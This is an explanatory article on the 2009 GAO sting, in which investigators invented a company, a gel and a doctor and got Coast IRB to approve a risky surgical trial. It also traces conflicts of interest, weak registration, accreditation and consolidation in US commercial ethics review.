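# The 2009 GAO sting on Coast IRB and conflicts of interest in commercial ethics review

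## How companies came to sell ethics review, before 2008

An institutional review board (IRB) is a panel of scientists and non-scientists that must approve a study on human subjects before it starts. Most American boards belong to universities and hospitals. A smaller number are companies that review studies for a fee, usually paid by the drug or device maker behind the study. In 2008 one of these companies, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, approved a surgical trial invented by undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress. The episode is a rare direct test of a reviewer that depends on fees from the people it reviews. The same arrangement arises when an AI developer pays an outside firm to audit its system.

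### What a review board decides

IRBs date from the 1970s and followed a series of scandals. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972, and at the Willowbrook State School in New York, other researchers deliberately infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, as the bioethicist Carl Elliott and the legal scholar Trudo Lemmens recounted in *Slate* in 2005. The remedy was to have people with no stake in the research decide the ethical questions. Gray (2000), introducing an issue of the health policy journal *The Milbank Quarterly*, pointed out that researchers were sometimes unaware of their subjects' interests, and that their own interest in getting an answer could conflict with those of their subjects.

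Federal rules require a board's approval for research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds and for research on products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, chiefly drugs and medical devices. Less (2009), who directed the FDA's Good Clinical Practice Program, described the agency's version of the rules for a congressional hearing. That version requires a board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It also bars members from voting on a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

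To approve a study, the board must find that it meets every criterion in section 56.111 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The main ones are these:

- the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and to the importance of the knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- the researchers will obtain and document each subject's informed consent;
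- the study adequately protects subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

The board may approve the study, require changes or reject it, and a trial under these rules cannot begin without its approval. It must review the study again at least once a year, and it can suspend or end its approval if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

The board has a legal veto, but it bases its decisions almost entirely on documents. Members read the protocol (the document that sets out what a study will do to its subjects and why), the consent form and any recruiting advertisements. *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), the summary volume of a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, records that officials at the six academic medical centres inspectors visited said they seldom went to see research sites. Five of the 11 independent boards that the inspectors interviewed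 had no routine policy of doing so. Robert Levine of Yale, a former editor of the journal *IRB*, told Congress the same year that boards "are not policing bodies, watchdogs, or auditing agents". Their founders had meant them to work with researchers as colleagues, which leaves them with little defence against an applicant who lies.

### From the university to the private clinic

The original rules were written for studies by a single investigator with government money and a small group of subjects in a teaching hospital. Drug companies then found it cheaper and quicker to test their products in doctors' offices and commercial test centres, often through contract research organisations (firms that run trials for other companies). The share of clinical trials held in academic settings fell from 63 per cent in 1994 to 26 per cent in 2004, according to Lemmens and Elliott in *Should Society Allow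 Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006). A doctor's office has no ethics committee of its own, so trials there needed an outside committee.

Companies sold ethics review through independent IRBs, boards that are not part of the organisation whose research they review. The oldest, Western IRB in Olympia, Washington, dates from 1968, but most opened in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Emergence of Independent Boards*, a companion volume in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), put their number at 15 or more, out of an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 boards of all kinds. The 11 in the inspectors' sample carried out an average of 256 first reviews each in 1997, and their caseload had grown by about 36 per cent in two years. Universities and hospitals also became customers, and by 2006 at least 26 academic institutions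 sent some or all of their reviews to for-profit boards.

Speed was the main attraction. The independent boards reported reaching a first decision in about 11 days on average, compared with about 37 days at the academic centres. One reason is that they hire people to be available, whereas university members are mostly volunteers with other jobs. One independent board was meeting four times a week. A single company can also review one protocol for all the sites of a large trial, which spares the sponsor (the company that initiates the trial) separate and possibly contradictory local reviews. Reports of harm from different sites then arrive in one place, which benefits subjects as well as sponsors.

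### Who pays, and what a refusal costs

Sponsors of privately funded research have wide freedom to choose the review board, and they usually pay for the review. The company that runs the board pays the board's members. Of seven independent boards that described their payment methods to the inspectors, four paid by the meeting, one paid by the protocol, and two used a mix. None of these methods rewarded members for voting to approve a study.

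A review company gets more work from approving a study than from refusing it, because the board must review an approved study every year and consider amendments and reports of injuries. A sponsor whose study is refused may also take its next trial to another firm. For the sponsor, delay means a later launch and lost sales. In *Institutional Review Boards*, testimony from the inspector general's regional head in Boston, Yessian (1999) said that sponsors count a long and burdensome review against a research site, so a board of any kind that tightens its procedures alone may put itself at a competitive disadvantage. Yessian concluded that only federal requirements could remove that disadvantage.

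The National Institutes of Health barred people who owned shares in a for-profit review board from taking part in that board's reviews of HHS-funded research. No such policy covered industry-sponsored studies, which made up the great majority of the independent boards' reviews.

### The argument over for-profit review

Lemmens and Freedman (2000), in *Ethics Review for Sale*, argued against the industry by analogy with administrative law. They held that a review board resembles a tribunal, so the legal rules on bias, which have always treated financial conflicts severely, should apply to it. A judge may not take fees from one party, however honest the judge seems. On this view, commercial review is flawed by its structure, even if the people who work in it are honest.

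In 2006 the journal *PLoS Medicine* published a debate on commercial ethics review between Lemmens and Elliott, who were critics of it, and Ezekiel Emanuel, then chief of bioethics at the National Institutes of Health. The critics argued that boards earn their income from clients who want approval and can take their business elsewhere. Defenders of the market replied that sponsors have reason to want a strict review, since it may prevent lawsuits, and that a board can attract clients through a reputation for rigour. Lemmens and Elliott answered that boards advertise speed, that lawsuits are rare and mostly end in sealed settlements, and that a settlement costs little compared with the profit from an earlier launch.

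Emanuel called for-profit status "a tax designation, not a quality indicator" and said that university boards have worse conflicts, because their members judge colleagues and their institutions want the money, prestige and access to new drugs that trials bring. Many of these institutions also charge companies about as much for a review as commercial boards do. The inspector general's findings support him. At one academic centre, research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget, and some hospital boards were part of the offices responsible for attracting research money.

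Emanuel's evidence that commercial boards do good work was thin. Four of the first eight organisations to win full accreditation were for-profit boards, which is some evidence of quality. He also noted that the FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at non-profit institutions. But if only about 15 of several thousand boards were independent, that is roughly the ratio to expect if both kinds broke the rules equally often. Emanuel added that the HHS Office for Human Research Protections had never suspended a for-profit board. Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, learned from the office's director that it had never suspended a non-profit board either, because it regulates institutions rather than boards. They concluded that no data existed on the quality of either kind.

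Two of the critics' examples involve boards with close personal ties to the firms they reviewed. At SFBC International, a large test centre in Miami, the wife of a vice-president owned a board that approved some of the trials. The owner of the Fabre Research Clinic in Houston, where a subject died, had founded the board that reviewed its studies. These ties are a more direct conflict than dependence on fees, and Emanuel fairly objected that the examples prove little about the large commercial boards. A more relevant example is a *Bloomberg Markets* report that Western IRB had once reversed a decision on a Johns Hopkins protocol under pressure from a sponsor, with alternates making up most of the panel. In Bowen (2006), *Research Ethics Boards*, Western's founder listed several errors in that article. She did not include the Hopkins story among them, but she wrote that there was never pressure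 to change a decision.

Bowen's main defence was that the review process at Western was "totally separate from the business". Members of a Canadian for-profit board described a similar separation in Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), *Research Ethics Boards*. The board's owners did not sit on it or vote, and its members were outside consultants who were paid for their time and held no share in the profits. This separation protects individual members from temptation, but the company can still choose the members and decide how fast reviews should go, and it still needs its clients to return. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that even a board that performed admirably would not refute their argument.

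Emanuel wanted outcome data before condemning anyone, but conceded that there was no validated measure of a board's quality and that nobody had run a head-to-head comparison. Lemmens and Elliott replied that one can rarely know whether money swayed a particular vote, which is why conflict-of-interest rules apply without proof that it did. Their argument is stronger on this point, because customers cannot reward quality they have no way to measure. The same problem counts against university boards, and both sides came to favour regional bodies that would take the choice of reviewer away from the researcher. The Swiss canton of Basel had already done something similar after a scandal over the recruitment of asylum seekers, by giving approved boards exclusive jurisdiction.

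### IRB shopping and the rule that never came

IRB shopping means submitting a protocol to several boards, or trying another board after a refusal, to get an easier or faster approval. The inspector general reported in 1998 that her office had heard of "a few situations" in which a sponsor or researcher had switched boards without telling the second about the first, and she recommended making such disclosure mandatory. Some independent boards supported the recommendation because they had no other way to learn that a competitor had rejected a study.

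In March 2002 the FDA issued an advance notice, the step before a proposed rule, on whether sponsors should have to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. The notice, FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), mostly listed difficulties. One was whether a sponsor should disclose only refusals, or also approvals and requests for changes. Another was that boards generally did not have to record their reasons for approving a study, so a second board might get a decision with no explanation and copy it defensively. The agency also doubted that it could detect a sponsor who failed to disclose an earlier review.

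The FDA received 55 comments and withdrew the proposal in January 2006. Most of the commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of IRB shopping and did not think it a significant problem, and many worried about workload and delay. The Office for Human Research Protections saw no sign of regular shopping in HHS-supported research. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) concluded that shopping either did not occur or did not justify a rule. This was weak evidence, because a board that receives a shopped protocol is the party least likely to know it, and the inspector general had placed the main risk outside HHS-supported research. Lemmens and Elliott complained that the FDA had asked the industry and accepted its answer.

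### Registration, assurances and the route for devices

Three credentials existed by then, and a layman could easily confuse them. One of them, registration, is an entry in HHS's list of boards. A board supplies its contact details and its members' names and qualifications, and HHS has no duty to verify this information. Before July 2009, boards that reviewed only private research did not have to register, and FDA (2009) acknowledged that it had never compiled a full list of the boards reviewing the trials it regulates.

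A Federalwide Assurance is a research institution's signed promise to HHS to follow the human-subjects rules. An institution needs one to receive federal money for such research. It must name at least one registered board in its application, and the law requires HHS to consider whether that board is adequate. Accreditation is a voluntary certificate from a private body, chiefly the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP). Unlike registration or an assurance, it is meant to judge quality.

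*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), GAO's testimony on the undercover test, explained the separate rules for medical devices. Before a trial of a significant risk device, one that could seriously harm subjects, the sponsor needs permission from both the FDA and an IRB. For a device without that risk, the IRB's approval is enough. Separately, a maker can obtain 510(k) clearance, the FDA's permission to market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A board that believes a device has this clearance has some reason to worry less about its safety. The FDA lists cleared devices in a public online database, so a board can check for clearance in minutes.

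### The 1998 warnings and the Ketek trial

In 1998 the HHS Office of Inspector General found that boards of every kind reviewed "too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". A typical recent meeting at the academic centres had lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm, or under two minutes per item. Boards barely followed studies after approving them, and neither the boards nor HHS tried to measure whether the boards protected anyone. The office said it was not claiming widespread abuse. In 2000 it found more enforcement but little progress on most of its recommendations, according to the National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001).

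Congress returned to the subject because of Ketek, an antibiotic. Representative Diana DeGette said that it caused liver failure and deaths in 2006, after investigators had given the FDA fraudulent data to win its approval. A whistleblower had reported the fraud to Copernicus IRB, another commercial firm, which was responsible for reviewing the trial. Representative Bart Stupak said that Copernicus let the study continue without examining the reports. Both accounts come from opening statements in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a March 2009 hearing at which nobody from Copernicus testified. Even if accurate, they show only that Copernicus failed to act on a warning during a trial, not that fees were the reason.

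The committee began investigating review boards in 2007. Its Democrats and Republicans then jointly asked GAO to test the system undercover. Stupak said they wanted to know whether boards were rubber-stamping studies, whether researchers were shopping for the fastest and cheapest approval, and whether government oversight was adequate. GAO started work in January 2008.

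## The undercover test and the end of Coast IRB, January 2008 to April 2009

### A fake company and a litre of gel

GAO investigators invented a company called Device Med-Systems, whose address was a mailbox in a Virginia strip mall. Its product, Adhesiabloc, was a gel that would supposedly reduce adhesions, the bands of scar tissue that can form after abdominal surgery. The investigators had no medical expertise. Gregory Kutz, the GAO director in charge of the test, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the investigators found a real protocol on the FDA's website, kept its format and made up the ingredients. According to Representative Stupak, the original protocol described a product that the FDA had withdrawn after deaths and infections.

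Under the protocol, an assistant would pour a litre of gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation, once the surgeon had left the room. Twenty weeks later, surgeons would operate again to see whether it had worked. The protocol identified only 2.5 per cent of the gel, as a substance based on the common solvent propylene glycol. The gel, Adhesiabloc, matched several of the FDA's published examples of a significant risk device.

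The investigators searched online for independent boards and chose three that seemed to require little initial paperwork. They forged a CV and a Virginia medical licence for a lead researcher, "Jonathan Kruger", and gave Coast a false 510(k) clearance number for the gel. In their first e-mails, they told the boards that they were shopping for an IRB. They avoided telephone calls, meetings and site visits. Kutz acknowledged that any of these would have exposed them.

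### A review board with a dog for a president

In a companion test, GAO invented a review board, Maryland Hause, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. HHS registered the board through an online form. HHS also approved a Federalwide Assurance for the fake device company, which had named the board as its reviewer. The names GAO gave HHS included April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona.

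The investigators advertised the fake board online and in newspapers as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" Five real companies enquired. A sixth sent in a protocol and asked the board to approve adding a clinic to a trial of invasive surgery already under way. Stupak said a research coordinator attributed the choice to the board's low price and quick turnaround. GAO declined the work, claiming financial trouble, and destroyed the documents. Because the trial used private money and no FDA-regulated product, the board could have approved the new clinic without registering with any federal agency.

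HHS had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and they did not check whether the information was true. Jerry Menikoff, who directed the Office for Human Research Protections, compared the register to a phone book and said that the inspector general had asked for a simple list in 1998. Erica Heath, the president of another independent review company, said in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) that GAO could have learned how registration worked by asking.

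That answer is fair for registration but weaker for assurances, because the law requires HHS to consider whether the board named in an assurance is adequate. Menikoff said such checks had mostly confirmed that a medical board had a doctor or two on it. He also argued that a fake study would have failed when its sponsor applied for federal money, since expert panels examine each proposal. GAO never applied, so it did not test that safeguard. But an assurance could help a fraudulent company even if it never sought federal money. Staff at one of the boards that rejected the gel study told GAO that the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

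### How Coast approved the study

Coast had opened in 2002, was named on more than 70 assurances, and had approved trials for major drug companies. Its board considered the Adhesiabloc study on 30 October 2008. The main reviewer, a gynaecologist named Dodd, was chief of staff at a California hospital and chaired that hospital's review board. He told the other members that the protocol looked fine and that the gel was "probably very safe". Representative DeGette, reading the minutes at the hearing, said the whole discussion took up about a paragraph.

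The board approved the study on condition that the company rewrite its consent form at a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote it using medical information from the internet. The board asked for no changes to the experiment itself, and on 6 November it gave final approval by seven votes to none.

According to Stupak, one doctor on the board asked whether the FDA had cleared the gel, but nobody checked. The doctor wrote to the other members that a lack of FDA approval "won't affect my recommendation". According to the minutes, the board nevertheless accepted the supposed clearance as evidence that the device needed no further risk assessment. No one asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol. The chair later told committee staff that she had relied on the medical recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol. Five of the seven members had medical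 backgrounds, but the unanimous vote seems to have depended largely on one doctor's reading.

### What Fox and Argus asked

The other two companies, Fox and Argus, sent back so many questions that GAO withdrew the study. Fox asked for the results of the animal tests and wanted to know whether the gel had harmed any animals. It also pointed out that the protocol had no quality control for sterility. Argus asked who made the gel, where the surgery would take place, how the company would choose the surgeons and who would take the tissue samples. Anyone who read the protocol closely could see that this information was missing.

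In later interviews, the manager at Fox called the protocol "awful" and "junk" and said she had worried about infection and sepsis. A board member at Argus called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said his colleagues had voted unanimously to reject it. These remarks got most of the attention at the hearing, but they are weaker evidence than the written questions. GAO collected the remarks after the undercover work, when both companies had reason to sound severe, and did not verify the claims about danger.

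The three boards may also have received different information, which weakens the comparison. Kutz told the hearing that GAO had supplied the 510(k) number "for the one IRB", meaning Coast. If Fox and Argus never received it, they had more reason than Coast to worry about safety. This can explain only part of the difference, because clearance would not have told Coast who was operating on the patients or what the animal tests had found.

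None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or the medical licence, which was dated 1990 even though Virginia requires doctors to renew their licences every two years. Fox and Argus stopped the study because it was bad, and Coast could have done the same without suspecting anyone of lying.

### Coupons, speed and an overruled board

Coast had sent GAO a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with a drawing of a car and an invitation to "coast through your next study". In the small print, Coast encouraged customers to try it and another board at the same time, and claimed that the FDA had lifted a ban on IRB shopping in 2005. There had been no ban, and the agency had only dropped the idea of a disclosure rule. Coast also advertised that it would provide approval documents the day after each board meeting, and in one testimonial a customer called it the quickest board they had ever worked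 with.

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, said that the coupon was ordinary marketing and that the company had since stopped using it. He also said that the board was separate from the business, and that its members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the money Coast made.

An earlier case at Coast casts doubt on that separation. In March 2007 the board considered an advertisement to recruit subjects for a drug trial. It asked for changes, and when the sponsor resubmitted the advertisement, the board refused it as coercive on 8 March and again on 15 March. On 19 March Darren McDaniel, then chief executive, appointed a new board member and told him to carry out an expedited review, in which one member decides alone. The new member approved the original version the same day. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) found that he lacked the necessary experience, that McDaniel had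 no authority to assign the review, and that the advertisement did not qualify for expedited review. McDaniel said he had not known of the refusals, although they were in the minutes.

The FDA suspended Coast's expedited reviews on 11 March 2008. It lifted the suspension on 21 May, after a new chief executive tightened the procedures, according to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* (2008). Dueber took over in late September, a few weeks before the Adhesiabloc vote. The advertisement is better evidence of commercial interference than anything in GAO's test, because a manager bypassed the board after it had said no. The board never rejected the gel study, and nothing in the hearing record suggests that management told it how to vote.

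Representative Edward Markey said that documents Coast had given the committee showed it had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed over five years, with one dissent among 2,492 individual votes. Dueber disputed the count. He said that Coast had approved more studies than that, that Markey might be looking at figures from an audit, and that the company's own audits had reversed some approvals. He promised a full list. Even if the count is right, a lack of refusals does not prove a lack of scrutiny, since applicants may withdraw when a board asks hard questions, as GAO did with Fox and Argus. Withdrawals do not explain the near absence of dissent as easily.

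Coast also never charged GAO for the review, though it may have hoped that a free review would bring later business. Kutz said that the investigators had supplied a credit card number and that "everybody else" had used it. The applicant paid Fox and Argus, and both still objected. Dependence on fees therefore cannot fully explain Coast's failure, and GAO's test could not separate its effect from that of haste or poor management.

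### Coast's defence

Dueber told the hearing that GAO had committed crimes, including mail fraud, wire fraud and forging a state medical licence. He argued that only the executive branch could run an undercover operation, and only with probable cause to suspect an offence. He said that the affair had cost Coast more than $100,000 and would force it to lay off at least five people, and that he would have preferred a conference of regulators and industry leaders. Stupak replied that nobody had defrauded Coast and that the company had not done its work. The legality of the operation has no bearing on whether the board had enough information to approve the study.

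Dueber's second argument was that Coast had followed the rules, which did not require a board to check credentials or look up a 510(k) number. He said the company had never dealt with a fraudulent sponsor before and had now added these checks to its procedures. This is a reasonable defence for missing the forgeries, especially as Fox and Argus missed them too. It does not excuse the medical review, because the rules do require a board to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Currien MacDonald, the medical director of a competing board, said in Katsnelson's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* that normal regulatory practice would have caught the study whether or not anyone was looking for a fake.

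Coast also maintained that the gel was safe. A few days before the hearing, it commissioned a report from a toxicology laboratory, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Dodd said that surgeons already used a similar product in similar volumes. Representative Greg Walden asked whether a finding that the ingredients were not known to be unsafe meant that the whole gel was safe to leave in a patient. Stupak pointed out that nobody could have tested the other 97.5 per cent of the gel, because GAO had never decided what it was.

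GAO did not establish that the gel was dangerous either, and the FDA's witness, Joanne Less, declined to judge it without a full description. But a board has to decide on the evidence it has, and Coast had almost none. Apart from the gel, the study would have exposed patients to the risk of a second operation at 20 weeks, which Representative Michael Burgess, a doctor, noted they would not normally have.

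### Whether the trial could have gone ahead

Stupak asked Kutz whether a real company could have started testing on women once it had Coast's approval. Kutz said he believed so. Less corrected him, explaining that Adhesiabloc was a significant risk device, so no company could lawfully have shipped it or enrolled a patient with Coast's approval alone.

Her correction matters because GAO's written testimony also said that a real company could have begun testing. But the FDA's safeguard depends partly on the board. When a sponsor presents a device as low-risk, the board is supposed to decide whether it agrees. If it disagrees, it must tell the sponsor, which must report this to the FDA within five days. Coast accepted the false clearance and made no such decision. Less conceded that the FDA would not necessarily know if a sponsor failed to report. A dishonest company could have used Coast's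 approval to recruit doctors and patients, though an honest one that misunderstood the rules might still have gone to the FDA.

### What three boards cannot show

Kutz told the hearing he could not say whether the results were "isolated cases or the tip of the iceberg". Three boards are too few to estimate how common such failures were. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, one failure in three would be statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent.

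GAO chose the three boards for their light paperwork, not at random, and Kutz said that Coast's coupon had also helped to attract the investigators. Heath called the three companies "the low-hanging fruit of the industry" and noted that two of them had still not approved the study. The selection probably made a failure more likely, so the result cannot be generalized to all independent boards. It also cannot show whether independent boards were worse than university boards, because GAO did not test any university boards.

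People in the business disagreed about how typical Coast was. MacDonald said it was not typical at all, though as a competitor he had an interest in saying so. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who had worked for a large independent board, said a small group of companies were careful, while others offered a quick turnaround and took applicants at their word.

The test is much better evidence about the rules than about the industry. A single case is enough to show that a registered board with major clients could approve a study this poor. It also shows that two other companies' objections did not prevent the approval, because neither company had to report them to Coast or the FDA.

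### Discovery and closure

On 23 February 2009 the House subcommittee wrote to Coast asking for its documents on Adhesiabloc. Dueber told Medical Device Daily that he wondered why the subcommittee had picked that study, and on 5 March he began to look into it. A team took three or four hours to find that the company, the clearance and the doctors' credentials were all false. The board withdrew its approval the next day, four months after granting it.

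Coast reported the fraud to the FBI, the Justice Department, the FDA and the state of Virginia, then announced its discovery to the press. Coast IRB's *Clinical Trial Fraud Detected by IRB* (2009) attributed the discovery to "a routine audit of the trial", which is hard to reconcile with Dueber's own account of the subcommittee's letter. Within days Coast had worked out that Congress was behind the study, and the subcommittee moved its hearing from 19 to 26 March. By then, Kutz said, an FDA investigator had approached federal prosecutors about charges against the fake company.

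At the hearing Dueber said that all seven members who had approved the study still worked with Coast and that nobody had lost a job over it. During a break, he asked Less for a full FDA audit of his company. The FDA instead cited five violations in a warning letter dated 14 April. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists them. Two were failures to make the findings on risk that every approval requires. The board had also failed to decide whether the device rules applied and how risky the device was, to ensure that the consent form contained the basic required elements, and to show that it could judge research against the law and professional standards.

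Under pressure from the FDA, Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new subjects join existing ones. The restrictions affected about 300 active studies and 3,000 investigators. *The Wall Street Journal* called this the FDA's largest shutdown of a review board to date, according to the Northwest Association for Biomedical Research's *Coast IRB and Undercover Operation* (2009). The FDA allowed patients already in the trials to continue. It said its action was precautionary and that it had no specific knowledge of inadequate protection in any of Coast's other studies.

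Dueber promised that within 30 days Coast would have different people and procedures and even a different name, but its customers did not wait for the changes. PharmaTimes (2009) quoted a letter to Coast's staff saying that "several key customers have already pulled their studies". One of them was reportedly the biotechnology company Genentech, according to The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors* (2009). The FDA's public warning about the overruled board a year earlier had not driven customers away on this scale. On 24 April 2009, less than a month after the hearing, Coast announced that it would hand its ongoing work to Chesapeake IRB, a competitor in Maryland, and close.

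## Commercial ethics review since 2009

### A wider register and a disclaimer

HHS and the FDA issued new registration rules for ethics boards on 15 January 2009, ten weeks before the Coast hearing. The rules were the main regulatory change that year, but they were not a response to the Coast affair. Since they took effect in July, boards that review only privately funded trials of drugs or devices have also had to register. These boards must renew their entries at least every three years and report roughly how many active studies they oversee.

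The agencies still accept registration entries without checking them. Menikoff told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that his office generally accepted any application whose list of members met the minimum requirements. The new rules would not keep out another fictitious board like Maryland Hause, which GAO invented and gave a dog as its president. A board still does not have to register if it reviews only research with no federal money and no FDA-regulated product, such as a privately funded study of a surgical technique.

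HHS responded to the undercover test with a disclaimer. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the department's website now states that neither registration nor an assurance means officials have evaluated a board's competence. The disclaimer is accurate, but it does not fulfil HHS's legal duty to judge the boards named in assurances. Marjorie Speers, then head of the accreditor AAHRPP, asked in *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* (2009) how the agencies could assure the public that research was safe if neither credential meant anything. Menikoff replied that an assurance bound an institution much like a contract.

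Representative DeGette had introduced a bill to reform the system in six sessions of Congress, and she reintroduced it in 2009. It would have strengthened the rules on conflicts of interest and applied federal rules to all research in or affecting interstate commerce, including most of the private studies those rules do not cover. The bill never became law. Congress took up one of the bill's aims in 2016, when it told the FDA to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule, the version that HHS and other federal agencies share.

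Federal rules require boards to have qualified members, as they did before 2009, but no agency licenses boards. No rule requires a board to check a doctor's licence or look up a device's clearance number, and none requires a sponsor to disclose an earlier refusal. Even Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told the committee that boards needed a shared database of the studies sponsors had submitted, but neither of the agencies that oversee boards has required one.

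### How accreditation works

The United States has no licensing system for ethics review boards, so the only outside judgement of a board's general quality comes from AAHRPP, the country's one active accreditor of human-research programmes. Universities, hospitals, government agencies, contract research organisations, drug companies, dedicated trial sites, and both for-profit and non-profit independent boards can apply. AAHRPP's *Find an Accredited Organization* listed 247 organisations in late 2025, compared with the 188 that Applied Clinical Trials' *Lucky 13* reported around 2009.

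An organisation applying for AAHRPP accreditation first compares its policies with AAHRPP's standards, which are based partly on the federal regulations, and corrects any gaps. The standards cover the organisation, its review board and its researchers. Reviewers from other research organisations then visit, read the policies and interview staff to see whether they understand them. AAHRPP's Council on Accreditation decides the outcome. Accreditation expires unless the organisation renews it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Quorum Review IRB Awarded Full Reaccreditation by AAHRPP* (2009) reported that Quorum, an independent board, had won a three-year renewal.

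GAO found that applicants paid between about $13,000 and $91,000 for a first accreditation, depending on the number of active studies, and then annual fees of about $6,000 to $28,000. AAHRPP therefore depends on fees from the organisations it judges, much as a commercial board depends on sponsors. But a board that dislikes AAHRPP's decision cannot apply to a rival accreditor and can only go without accreditation.

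AAHRPP's conflict-of-interest rules apply to individuals and do not cover AAHRPP's own interest in keeping its customers. Reviewers may not assess an organisation if they or a close relative have worked for or advised it in the past two years, and anyone with ties to one independent board may not review another. Staff, directors and council members may not do outside consulting on accreditation, although visiting reviewers may.

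AAHRPP publishes the names of organisations with full or qualified accreditation. It does not name those on probation, or those whose accreditation it has withheld or revoked, because it treats the process as confidential. If a board disappeared from the list, a sponsor or patient could not tell whether AAHRPP had expelled it or the board had chosen not to renew. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its warning letters.

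Accreditation is voluntary but has commercial value. Pfizer said in 2009 that it would use only central boards with AAHRPP accreditation. AAHRPP also requires the trial sites it accredits to use accredited boards or check that other boards meet its standards, according to CenterWatch's *AAHRPP Accredits First Independent Investigative Site*. Speers preferred such incentives to compulsory accreditation, which she feared would weaken standards so that every board could pass. HHS later considered accreditation when revising the Common Rule but did not adopt it.

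### Whether accreditation would have caught Coast

Speers said that AAHRPP had accredited none of the three boards in GAO's test, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reported that Coast would transfer its trials to "other accredited IRBs", which implies that Coast was accredited. Speers is the better source because she ran the accreditor, and CenterWatch may have chosen its words loosely. Her statement does not rule out an earlier accreditation that had lapsed, which AAHRPP's confidentiality policy makes hard to check.

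Fox and Argus were also unaccredited, and both objected to the gel study, so Coast's lack of accreditation does not explain its failure. Speers argued that accredited central boards are supposed to check researchers' credentials and that they do this well. Such checks might have exposed the fake doctor. But Coast failed more seriously in how it discussed the risks, and experts and federal officials told GAO that AAHRPP's process focuses on policies and paperwork. AAHRPP's reviewers do not audit a board's meetings or decisions, or speak to research subjects.

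In 2009 AAHRPP looked at 219 inspections by the FDA's drug centre and found that 73 per cent of the 30 at accredited organisations ended with no action, compared with 53 per cent of the 189 elsewhere. A news brief reported this under a misleading headline, *Accredited IRBs fare better during FDA inspections* (2009). The FDA had inspected the researchers who ran the trials, not the boards. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and well-run organisations may also be more likely to seek accreditation. More than a decade later, FDA and HHS officials told GAO that there was no evidence that accreditation improved a board's quality.

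### From dozens of boards to two companies

The number of independent boards rose until about 2007, when they began to merge. Western IRB and Copernicus, the board criticised over the Ketek trial, combined in 2012 to form WCG, which then bought four more boards. Chesapeake and Schulman Associates had bought six boards between them before they merged in 2017 to form Advarra, which has since bought three others. In April 2021 the federal register listed 31 organisations running independent boards. GAO estimated that only 19 were still operating at the time of its review.

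Some of Coast's studies became part of this consolidation through Chesapeake. Other boards apparently took the rest, according to reports at the time. Menikoff's office worked with Coast during the transfer to protect the subjects. AAHRPP lists Advarra as first accredited in May 2004, 13 years before the company existed, so Advarra presumably inherited the accreditation from Chesapeake.

Private equity firms, which buy and combine companies to sell them at a profit, paid for much of the mergers among independent boards. The boards had become profitable enough to attract them. In 2021 WCG and Advarra handled about 92 per cent of the drug research that independent boards reviewed, according to FDA data. Independent boards reviewed 48 per cent of all drug research that year, so the two companies reviewed roughly 44 per cent of the total.

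The experts GAO interviewed disagreed about the effects of private equity investment in review boards. One said that boards with private equity money had well-trained staff and ample resources, which led people to trust their reviews. Most of the experts worried that pressure for profit or speed had made these boards less attentive to possible harm. GAO also described two conflicts of interest that had received little attention in the earlier debate. A review company may sell other services to the same sponsors, such as advice on designing a trial, and its investors may own shares in companies whose products it reviews. Boards told GAO that they kept their members away from the consulting staff and prevented investors from seeing protocols.

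Consolidation probably makes IRB shopping harder, since a sponsor turned away by one of the two large companies has only one other large company to try. But a bad reviewing habit at either company could now affect far more trials than Coast handled.

### One board for many sites

Federal policy has also sent work to independent boards. The FDA recommended in 2006 that multi-site trials use a single board. The National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it would expect this for the multi-site studies it funds, starting in 2018, and the revised Common Rule has required it for most joint research with HHS support since January 2020. In September 2022 the FDA proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates.

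Universities had been reluctant to use outside boards because they feared liability for the boards' mistakes. In March 2009 HHS asked for comments on holding the boards responsible, and in 2010 it told a medical centre that the outside board, not the institution, would be liable for the board's breaches. By 2021 about 46 per cent of AAHRPP-accredited organisations other than independent boards sent more than a tenth of their protocols to outside boards.

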